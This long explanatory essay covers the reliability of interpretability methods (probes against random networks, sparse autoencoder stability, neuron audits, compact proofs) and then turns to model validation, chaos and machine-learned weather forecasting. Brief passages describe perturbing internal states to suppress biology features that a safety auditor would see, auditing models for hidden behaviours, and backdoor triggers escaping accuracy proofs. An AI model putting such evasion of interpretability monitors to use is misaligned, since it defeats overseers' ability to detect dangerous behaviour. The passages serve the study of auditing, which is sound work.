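Researchers have to look inside a network to find out how it uses its inputs. One common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input, such as whether a film review is positive, from the numbers inside the network. People can easily mistake a successful probe for a faithful explanation of how the network uses its inputs.

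In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis, which tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for their number, found some whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. If there is nothing to find and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests produce about 50 false alarms.

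*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights, so that it had learned nothing. A correlation analysis and a probe still found apparent signs that the network distinguished positive from negative film reviews. The paper lists earlier studies in which saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and methods for finding circuits also gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

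Correcting for the number of tests removes the false correlations, but the probe still succeeds. A random network turns different words into different numbers, so a probe can learn which numbers go with words like "awful". Its success shows that the information is present, but not that the network has learned to compute or use it.

The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against alternatives. In the simplest version, researchers score the explanation on the trained network, then randomise the weights B times and repeat the whole analysis on each random network. The p-value is

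p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well)/(B + 1).

With 100 random networks, none of which does as well as the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

This test changes the results of three standard probing experiments. For film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers passed the test.

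The remaining experiment tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the internal numbers of a small language model. The vectors for the words in the place names explained about 45% of the variation before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and the last trained layers did clearly better than their random versions. The evidence supports the claim that much of the map was already in the word vectors and the trained layers made it somewhat clearer, which is a weaker claim than that the network has learned a map.

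Doing better than a random network is still a weak test, because several incompatible explanations may pass it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a network that has one input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who switches B off finds that A alone reproduces the output, and concludes that A is the mechanism. A colleague who switches A off reaches the same conclusion about B. The two explanations are equally simple because the units are interchangeable, so simplicity can't be used to choose between them.

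Further interventions can distinguish between these explanations. If A is set to 0 and B is left alone, the network still outputs X, but the explanation that mentions only A predicts 0. Setting only B to 0 refutes the explanation that mentions only B in the same way, so only the explanation that includes both units fits every result. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. The paper therefore recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, which explanations they allowed and how they measured error. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them.

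### Replacement networks

Many explanations of language models come from replacement networks, which imitate part of a model in a form people can read. Researchers adopted them because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things.

Ladner and Althoff study two common types. Both start from the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer of a transformer reads and updates. In the smallest GPT-2, this list h has 768 entries. A sparse autoencoder turns it into a much longer list, in which nearly all entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild h:

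SAE(h) = D · φ(E·h + b) + c ≈ h.

Here E and D are matrices of weights, b and c are lists of constants, and φ is a function such as the ReLU. Each entry of the longer list is a feature. Another language model labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. A transcoder has the same form but approximates the output of a layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) rather than its own input. The MLP is the part of the layer that processes each token separately.

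If a small rewording leaves a sentence's meaning unchanged, we might expect the most active features to stay the same. Ladner and Althoff tested this by comparing the 20 most active features before and after three changes: replacing one word with a synonym, replacing every content word before the target word with a synonym, and having a language model rephrase the sentence. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of features that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. Two lists of 20 that share k features have an overlap of k/(40 − k). The table gives averages over all layers:

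| Model | Replacement network | One synonym | All synonyms | Full paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
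| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

For GPT-2's autoencoder, an overlap of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features remain after one word is replaced with a synonym. After a full paraphrase, the overlap is 0.13, which means that about five remain, and in the worst layer only about two do. These figures come from attacks, and a better attack might find a lower overlap, so they are only upper limits on the worst case.

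Ladner and Althoff illustrate the danger with a sentence that asks how someone could "culture" a sample using laboratory equipment available online. Four of the eight features it activates most in Gemma 2 2B concern biology, which might alert a safety auditor. They made versions of the sentence with one word replaced by a synonym, such as "someone" by "somebody", and searched the region of internal states spanned by these versions for a point that suppressed the biology features. They found one where none of the four remained in the top eight. But this point may not correspond to any real sentence, so the example doesn't show that writing "somebody" would deceive the auditor.

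High overlap also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, since a replacement network whose features never changed would have perfect overlap and reveal nothing about the model. A faithful explanation should change when the model's computation does. Replacing one word with a synonym changes GPT-2's own next-token prediction in 21% of cases, so some of the instability in the features may accurately reflect instability in the model.

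A more direct measure of faithfulness is δ, the largest difference in any single number between the replacement's output and what it imitates, across all internal states in a region. A verifier proves an upper bound on δ, and attacks supply a lower bound. For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the verified bound is below 1, which is still a substantial error because adversarial rewording changes the residual stream by similar amounts. The difference grows in later layers, arguably until the features no longer support a meaningful interpretation. The lower bound rises as well as the upper one, so the growth isn't just the result of a loose proof. Transcoders generally have a larger δ than autoencoders. GPT-2's transcoder has the highest overlap in the table, so its features are stable, but they describe the model less accurately.

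Training can narrow the gap. Ladner and Althoff retrained the autoencoder for GPT-2's layer 6 and included the size of the verified difference in the training error. The verified bound fell by about 90%. The new autoencoder also used 81% fewer features at a time, 13.9 on average.

The features remained fragile, however. A feature is certain to stay among the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value. Only two or three of the original 20 passed this test. More may stay in the top 20 in practice, because the test assumes that all the other features reach their highest values at once. Ladner and Althoff attribute the poor result to GPT-2's instability, which is reasonable now that the autoencoder follows the model much more closely. They also warn that even a faithful replacement can lack a feature for something dangerous, which an auditor would then never see.

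### Reading the neurons directly

If people could understand a model's own neurons, they wouldn't need replacement networks, which introduce errors. In 2023, understanding the neurons seemed unlikely. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things first detected one thing and then came to detect related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

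The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation can be and still count. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings.

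Independent evidence supports part of Cammarata's view. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), by Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic, examines what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is John the evangelist. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John", so some neurons may have seemed confusing because researchers looked only at their inputs.

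Another difficulty is how many neurons a model uses at once. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter for each token. In one model, they kept only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the parts of each layer the model selected for a token. The model's loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by just 2.9%.

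inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. Suppose every neuron had a correct label that took ten seconds to read. Reading the labels for one token of the largest model's output would take about 99 eight-hour days, and the reader would still have to work out how the neurons interact. In Lipton's terms, the model might be decomposable, but it would be nowhere near simulatable.

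A narrower question may involve far fewer neurons. In their work on safety applications, Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of models before and after fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). The comparison helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in the models. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how networks work, but over the past year it has shifted towards finding the causes of specific unwanted behaviours and detecting misbehaviour that doesn't show in a model's written reasoning.

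## How understanding a network's mechanism shortens a proof about it

General-purpose verifiers use a network's weights without any account of what the weights do. Someone who knows which algorithm the weights carry out may be able to rule out most cases in advance and prove the same property with much less computation. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that algorithm. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of this understanding on verification in an early experiment on toy models.

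### The largest of four numbers

The team trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has a single layer with one attention head, no MLP, and about 8,300 parameters. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Training used 384,000 random sequences, which cover at most 2.3% of them, but the trained networks were right on 99.92% of all inputs on average.

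In the first of the mechanism's two steps, the network gives each of the four numbers an attention score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. A number's share is proportional to e raised to its score. The score rises by about 1.24 on average when the number rises by 1, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is 1 smaller. If the largest number is 40, it gets about 53% of the attention when the other three are all 39, and about 98% when they are all 36.

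The network then copies the number it attends to, because each number mostly raises the output score for that number. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only one sequence in 7,000.

Two other influences are weak: the order of the numbers, and a direct path by which the last number affects the output without passing through attention. When the team removed the effect of order on the attention scores, average accuracy hardly changed.

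### Why a proof has to assume the worst

The proofs establish lower bounds on accuracy, such as "this network is right on at least 95% of all inputs". Each proof combines a mathematical argument with a record of running a program on one network's weights. The argument is written once and shows that, for any network of this design, the program's output never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Because the argument is short compared with the record, Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

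The simplest such program tries all 16.8 million inputs. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network's mechanism, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ (1.4 × 10¹⁴) operations.

A shorter program has to treat many inputs together, so it doesn't compute exactly what every part of the network does on each one. Suppose attention puts the right answer at least 10 points ahead of every wrong one, and the direct path can change this lead by at most 3 points. The right answer then wins whatever the direct path does. If the direct path could change the lead by up to 12 points, the program would have to count these inputs as errors, even if the direct path helps on all of them. Assuming typical behaviour instead of the worst case would give a higher accuracy figure, but that figure could exceed the true accuracy, so it wouldn't be a lower bound.

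### Shorter proofs guarantee less

The team devised 102 proof methods. The table shows six of them, with results averaged over the 151 networks. The last column counts the values that the proof must compute because the interpretation doesn't supply them. Brute force needs 64 output scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs, which makes 2³⁰ values.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained values |
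|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (brute force) | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Separate paths through the network | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Paths, and greater attention to larger numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, without an averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| The same, with averaging and simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| A simplified direct path with a crude error limit | 2²¹ | 0.0003% | 2¹³ |

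The 95.3% proof relies on the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For the sequence 50, 20, 30, 10, the proof checks simpler sequences that keep the largest and last numbers and use at most one other number from the original, such as 50, 20, 20, 10 and 50, 30, 30, 10. Gross and colleagues prove that if a network of this design is right on all the simpler sequences, it is also right on the original. The proof also assumes the least favourable order, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy only slightly because order hardly matters. The number of cases grows with 64³ instead of 64⁴, and the total work falls by a factor of about four million.

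The 70.2% proof uses more of the mechanism. If nearly all the attention goes to the largest number, it matters little which small numbers accompany it. The proof therefore chooses a gap, typically between 1 and 5, and treats every number at least that far below the largest as if it were the most harmful of them. It counts a sequence as an error if another number is closer to the largest than this gap. In the most closely studied network, this counts about 6.9% of all sequences as errors. The proof is about 16 times shorter than the 95.3% proof, but its guarantee is 25 percentage points lower.

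Adding the separate minimums of two parts can give a total that is much too low, a problem that also affects interval arithmetic and additive models with shared inputs. The proof's averaging step addresses this by moving the average behaviour of one part into the other before taking the minimums, so that large terms with opposite signs cancel. Without this step, the guarantee falls by half.

A short proof can also guarantee very little. The last method in the table guarantees the right answer on only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. A proof of about the same length guarantees it on 63.3% of them by using a better limit on the error from simplifying the direct path.

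Understanding a network's mechanism saves more computation when the input is longer. For a network that finds the largest of 20 numbers, a brute-force proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, more than any computer could perform. The method based on separate paths took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average, compared with 94.1% for five numbers.

### Faithful interpretations give better bounds

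Across all the methods, proofs that use more understanding of the network tend to give weaker guarantees, because they use that understanding to leave out more of the network, which loses information. Among proofs of the same kind, a more faithful interpretation gives a stronger guarantee.

To test this, Gross and colleagues examined the table of attention scores, which has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the network might attend to. According to the interpretation, only the column matters, so all the rows should be the same. Singular value decomposition splits such a table into one dominant pattern and a series of corrections. On average, the dominant pattern was about 620 times as strong as the largest correction. A higher ratio means the interpretation is more faithful to the network, and networks with higher ratios received better guarantees from proofs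 of equal length. In the clearest case, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in guarantees between networks.

### Structureless noise

Even the small corrections complicate the proof. After removing the main patterns from the attention scores of one network, the team found a remainder that looked like noise. It changed the difference between any two scores in a row by at most 1.85, measured before the network divides the scores by √32. That is harmless, since raising a number by 1 adds about 7 to its score on the same scale.

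However, finding 1.85 requires multiplying four matrices, which a shorter proof is meant to avoid. If the proof instead bounds the size of each matrix separately and combines the worst cases, the overall bound is 43, 97 or 2,732, depending on the method. With a bound of 43, the proof can't rule out that the network attends more to 34 than to 40, and with a bound of 2,732, the noise could outweigh the whole range from 0 to 63.

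The worst case is so much larger because random errors partly cancel. A hundred independent errors of +1 or −1 typically add up to about 10 in either direction, but they could add up to 100. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it includes a reason why the errors don't all point the same way. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short reason exists. Multiplying out some of the matrices, after removing their main patterns, lowers the limit to 5.7, but the extra computation reduces the saving.

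The team suggests that future work might replace worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behaviour. This would give up certainty, and here a simple estimate would have been too optimistic. When the team filled the four matrices with random values of similar size, the largest difference was about 1.31, well below the actual 1.85, so the noise evidently had some structure. The team guesses that training tolerates larger errors for larger numbers because the largest number then tends to be further above the next largest.

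### Proofs as tests of explanations

Later studies applied the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had explained most of this kind of network, but not how its 512 MLP neurons work. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve. They used this to bound the approximation error without running the network on every input.

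In the main network, the limits on the error range from 48% to 70%, while the true error is 3% to 5%. The worst case is again far from the truth because the proof has to assume that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere, and it can't account for cancellation between regions with too many rectangles and regions with too few.

A proof can also help to choose between explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier papers had given different explanations of such networks, and Wu and colleagues proposed a fuller one that unifies them. Their proof builds an idealised network that follows this explanation exactly and is so symmetrical that a single run checks it on all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements. The proof then sets an upper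 limit on how far the real network's output scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the right answer leads in the idealised network by more than this limit, the real network must also be right.

The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but close to 0% for about half. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks where it failed worked differently from how the explanation described. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations guaranteed nothing for any network.

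A failed proof doesn't refute an explanation, since the proof may make poor use of it. A strong guarantee is better evidence for an explanation than interventions on parts of a network. Wu and colleagues show that interventions earlier researchers had used to support one explanation gave similar results on a network that the explanation could not fit. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

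### Circuits with guarantees

Verification can also help people find the mechanism. A circuit is a set of components that should reproduce a network's behaviour on a task while all the other components stay fixed. Researchers usually test circuits on sample inputs, so a circuit may stop matching the network when an input changes slightly.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) join the network and the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same input to both. They then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the two outputs stay close for every small change to the input. Their algorithm starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, leaving it out only if the proof succeeds.

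On four sets of images, all the resulting circuits were robust, as the algorithm guarantees, compared with only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling. The certified circuits were slightly larger, with an average of 19.2 filters instead of 16.5 on CIFAR-10, but finding one on that dataset took about 50 minutes instead of a fraction of a second.

Removing components one at a time can leave unnecessary parts behind. Suppose one component computes the right output and two others cancel each other. Removing only one of those two breaks the circuit, but removing both does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that their algorithm avoids this problem under certain conditions, one of which is that the circuit must keep working when the values of the excluded components vary.

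The guarantee is that the circuit agrees with the network near chosen inputs. The network may still be wrong near those inputs, and someone still has to work out what the circuit's components do.

### Larger models

All these networks are small. The transformers that Yip and colleagues studied have about 200,000 parameters, roughly 25 times as many as those Gross and colleagues studied, but the error limits cover only the MLP. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that compact proofs and certified circuits are still confined to small models because the techniques are hard to scale.

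Work on larger transformers offers weaker or narrower guarantees. *BlockCert* (2025) issues certificates for pre-trained transformers one block at a time. Anyone can check these certificates by computer, but they measure how well an extracted mechanism matches the network on particular data. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* covers small regions around an input, but it followed mechanisms through at most four layers, in a synthetic transformer.

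According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to proofs about larger models is that people have had to write them by hand. AI models that can write long formal proofs may help, but they would still need an accurate account of the mechanism and a reason why small errors don't build up over many layers. Gross and colleagues call scaling an open question, and think the answer depends largely on whether interpretability will scale.

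The experiment is good evidence that an accurate account of a network's mechanism can replace an enormous amount of checking, but weak evidence that this will work for large language models, because nobody has such an account for them. The task was also unusually easy to specify, since four numbers always have a definite maximum.

Even a strong bound on accuracy may not be enough to show that a network is safe. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy leaves nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences unproved. The toy networks are right on most of these, but if a network had a planted backdoor, the inputs that trigger the backdoor could be among the unproved ones.

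## When the equations are clear but the physical system is not

The braking formula, d = v²/(2μg), is easy to follow and has no hidden mechanism. One calculation proved that d stays below 155 m for every speed from 10 to 30 m/s and every friction coefficient μ from 0.3 to 0.8. A driver who relies on that limit can still crash on ice, where μ may be 0.1. At 20 m/s, the formula gives 29 m for μ = 0.7 and 204 m for μ = 0.1.

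Ice, water, tyre wear and temperature enter the stopping-distance formula only through μ, the coefficient of friction, and somebody has to supply its value. At 20 m/s, a car needs about 2 m more than predicted if μ is 0.65 instead of the assumed 0.7, but 204 m more if it is 0.05 instead of the assumed 0.1. The grip can also change during the stop. If the car starts braking at the same speed on a dry road (μ = 0.7) and reaches ice (μ = 0.1) after 10 m, it slides for another 134 m.

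Not knowing μ also makes the formula hard to test. If we know only that μ lies between 0.1 and 0.7, any braking distance between 29 and 204 m agrees with the formula. Babuška and Oden therefore require modellers to quantify the uncertainty in the inputs before judging a model valid or invalid. They consider validation harder than verification. With the braking formula, a calculator can do the arithmetic, but a driver can't measure the grip of a road the car hasn't reached.

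### Open systems and partial confirmation

Oreskes and colleagues argue that this difficulty is permanent for models of nature. In their example, someone promises to stay at home and work if it rains, but when it rains, they are out because of a death in the family. The promise was sincere, but it didn't mention every circumstance that could interfere. A prediction about nature can fail in the same way, so nobody can prove it true unless the system is closed to outside influences.

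Natural systems are never closed in this sense. A groundwater model needs a value for how easily water flows through each block of rock, and the blocks may be kilometres wide. Geologists usually measure this on a much smaller scale, and the relation between the two scales is uncertain. Drilling enough holes to measure every block could itself change the flow. The measurements also rest on assumptions, for example that the minerals and the water have reached chemical equilibrium, although many rocks contain evidence that they have not.

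Different models can also fit the same data. Suppose a car stops from 20 m/s in 51 m. One modeller concludes that the road is level and μ is 0.4. Another concludes that μ is 0.45 and the road slopes down by 5%, so that μ + G is again 0.4. Both models predict the same stopping distance at every speed in that direction, so measuring more stops there can't show which is right. For cars coming the other way at 20 m/s, the level-road model predicts 51 m and the sloping-road model predicts 41 m. If the road slopes, the level-road model contains two errors, a missing slope and a friction coefficient that is too low, which cancel only for cars going downhill.

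The last premise is that although a true model's predictions will match the observations, a match doesn't prove that the model is true. Similarly, if someone always stays home when it rains, finding them at home doesn't prove that it is raining. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that observations can only partly confirm a model, with numerous and varied matches making it more probable. In their view, models are most useful for exploring "what if" questions and for finding out which measurements to make next.

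This logic applies to every general claim about the world, including Newton's laws, as Oreskes and colleagues accept, so it gives no reason to trust the braking formula more than a groundwater model. Their evidence about past forecasts is more useful. They cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions with what had happened years later. None of the models had predicted accurately. Some modellers had misunderstood the system, and others had failed to anticipate changes in it. In several cases, modellers had tuned the model to a record too short to include the full range of natural conditions.

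### Validation for a stated purpose

Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, replies that validation is meant to show that a model meets stated performance requirements, under stated conditions, for a stated use, not that the model is true. If the conditions change, the modeller has to validate it again. Rykiel agrees with Oreskes and colleagues that nobody can validate a model's theory in this way, and adds that a model can predict well even if its mechanism is wrong. A model can therefore be valid for forecasting even if it fails as a scientific theory.

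Sargent (2005) explains in *Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* that modellers usually find it impractical to test a model under every condition in which people will use it, so they test until they have enough confidence for its purpose. A model that fails under any one set of conditions is invalid, but passing many tests doesn't guarantee that it is valid under untested conditions.

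These replies answer the claim that validation is impossible if people can test the model under the conditions of its intended use. A road engineer can do this by measuring stopping distances on wet and icy roads. Testing is much harder for one of Oreskes and colleagues' main examples, the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, because its safety depends on how groundwater behaves over many thousands of years. Nobody can wait that long to check a prediction, and the rock may change in the meantime.

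### A one-line rule that is hard to predict

Even a system that is closed and perfectly understood can be unpredictable. Take a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with

4x(1 − x).

If x starts at (5 − √5)/8, or about 0.3455, it alternates forever between that value and about 0.9045. The table compares this sequence with one that starts 10⁻¹⁰ higher.

| Step | Exact start | Start 10⁻¹⁰ higher | Difference |
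|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3455 | 0.3455 | 0.0000000001 |
| 10 | 0.3455 | 0.3455 | 0.0000001 |
| 20 | 0.3455 | 0.3456 | 0.0001 |
| 30 | 0.3455 | 0.2429 | 0.10 |
| 32 | 0.3455 | 0.7778 | 0.43 |

The error roughly doubles at each step, so an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ grows to about 0.86 after 33 steps (2³³ × 10⁻¹⁰), and the forecast becomes useless. This sensitivity to the starting value is characteristic of chaos. Rounding has the same effect as a measurement error, so the sequence computed with 16 digits no longer matches the true one after about 53 steps, even if the computer does every multiplication as accurately as those digits allow.

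Some statements about the sequence remain easy to prove. For any x from 0 to 1, the product x(1 − x) is between 0 and 1/4, so the next value also lies between 0 and 1. Repeating this argument at each step proves that x never leaves this range. Mathematicians can also prove that, for almost every starting value, x spends a third of its time below 0.25 in the long run. A verifier could therefore certify a specification about bounds or averages for a system whose state nobody can forecast.

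### Lorenz's finite horizon

With this rule, better measurement always extends the forecast. Making the starting value a thousand times more accurate adds about 10 steps, and doing so again adds another 10. But in 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that forecasts of the atmosphere may have a time limit that better measurement can't extend.

The reason is that the atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, and small ones change faster than large ones. An error in a small eddy soon spoils the forecast of eddies twice as large, then of those twice as large again. In a standard theory of turbulence, halving the size of an eddy multiplies the time this takes by about 0.63. Suppose, for illustration, that an error takes one day to spread from 500 km to 1,000 km. An error that starts at ever smaller scales then reaches 1,000 km after

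1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … ≈ 2.7 days.

The sum has a limit because each term is 0.63 times the one before. With these numbers, if every motion down to about 1 km were observed, perfect knowledge of everything smaller would extend the forecast by only 38 minutes. Lorenz himself estimated that individual cumulus clouds can be predicted about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead.

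Lorenz derived these limits from simplified equations, and they depend on how much energy the small motions contain. If the energy falls off fast enough at small scales, the terms stop shrinking and the horizon disappears. Simulations that solve the physical equations support Lorenz's view. In experiments described in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), very small disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, and reducing them further brought diminishing returns. Researchers still debate where the limit lies and how much it matters in practice.

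### Computational irreducibility

Chaos makes forecasting hard when the data are inexact, but computational irreducibility, an idea the physicist Stephen Wolfram put forward in the 1980s, would make it hard even with exact data. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its state after many steps much faster than by working through the steps.

The chaotic rule above is reducible, meaning that a formula can give a later value without computing the ones before it. If x = sin²θ, then 4x(1 − x) = sin²(2θ), so the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ). But predicting the thousandth value still requires measuring θ to more than 300 digits, because the formula multiplies any error in θ by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹.

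In the 1960s, computer scientists proved that no method can predict the output of any given program after t steps while using far fewer than t steps itself. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that uses it to predict the program's own output and then outputs the opposite. The program would finish within t steps, and the prediction would be wrong.

Very simple systems can run arbitrary programs, so the result applies to them too. Rule 110 updates a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At each step, a cell becomes 0 if it and its two neighbours are all equal or if only its left neighbour is 1. Otherwise it becomes 1. Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that this rule can carry out any computation, so no method can predict what every starting pattern will lead to with drastically less work than running the rule.

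These theorems show only that some cases are hard, not that a particular pattern is irreducible, let alone a storm. Wolfram's broader claim, that irreducibility is common in nature, is a conjecture. A process that is irreducible in detail can also be predictable in outline. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that merging blocks of cells and dropping some of the detail makes some seemingly irreducible cellular automata predictable. Forecasters, too, usually need to know where a storm will go without knowing the path of each gust.

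### Opaque models that forecast the weather

Weather forecasting is a good test of how much clear equations matter, because people can compare every forecast with the outcome within days. Traditional forecasts come from computers that solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the best of these systems. Newer, competing systems are neural networks that take the state of the atmosphere at one time and predict the state 6 to 24 hours later. Repeating this step produces a longer forecast.

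The networks learn from about 40 years of reconstructed weather. By one earlier estimate, forecasting from past data would take 10³⁰ years of records, because the forecaster would have to find a past day almost identical to today. Yet according to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, the networks now outperform the best equation-based models on many common measures, with a tiny fraction of the computation. In July 2025, ECMWF put a set of 51 machine-learned forecasts into daily operation beside its physics-based system. It reported gains of up to 20%, including for surface temperature.

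This success still depends partly on physical equations. The reconstructed weather comes from combining observations with a physics-based model, and most networks start their forecasts from an estimate of the current atmosphere made in the same way. ECMWF is working to remove the need for that estimate. Its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a system, now running in real time, that forecasts directly from observations.

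### More accurate because less realistic

Machine-learned weather models forecast well but don't reproduce Lorenz's butterfly effect. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues gave them large starting errors, the errors grew about as fast as in equation-based models. Very small errors should grow faster than large ones, but in the machine-learned models they grew at the same slow rate. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) cites similar findings for Pangu-Weather, an early model that makes one forecast at a time, and for GenCast, which produces many possible forecasts.

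Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained a network to run the weather backwards. Running physical equations backwards fails quickly because friction and the spreading of heat, when reversed, magnify every error. The network still reconstructed past weather with some skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the forward version. It had evidently learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

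They trace both oddities, and much of the accuracy, to missing detail in the training data. They tested this with equations in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well and had no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at every time step behaved much more like the true system, with rapid error growth and failed backward runs, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. All the networks had the same design, so the difference came from the data. The explanation is that a network can learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without reproducing the small motions, whose errors would otherwise spread.

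Results from Pangu-Weather support the same conclusion. It has separate networks for different time steps, and the 24-hour network is skilful for 9.3 days. The one-hour network, run alone, has more realistic error growth but is skilful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less clear-cut because the one-hour network has to run 24 times to cover a day, so its errors have more chances to build up.

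These results matter for claims that Lorenz's horizon is too short. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports skilful retrospective forecasts at least 33 days ahead, made by adjusting the starting conditions to reduce the forecast error. The adjustments required knowing the later weather, so a forecaster couldn't have made them at the time. If machine-learned models lack the fast error growth that produces Lorenz's limit, their long forecasts are weak evidence that the atmosphere lacks it too.

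### Weather without precedent

Physical equations might have an advantage in weather unlike any on record, because the same laws still apply. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on temperatures and winds in 2018 and 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 records for their place and month. 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, counting each grid cell separately. ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast beat three leading neural models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, on heat, cold and wind records at nearly all lead times, although the neural models were mostly better on ordinary weather. The neural models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their outputs had a soft limit.

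Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that this comparison is unfair. The three neural models were trained to minimise the average size of their errors, typically squared errors, which rewards forecasting the mean. If there is a 90% chance of 30 °C and a 10% chance of a record 40 °C, the mean is 31 °C. A model that forecasts 31 °C will miss every such record, even if the probabilities behind that mean are exactly right. The physics-based run instead simulates one possible course of the weather, which sometimes includes the record.

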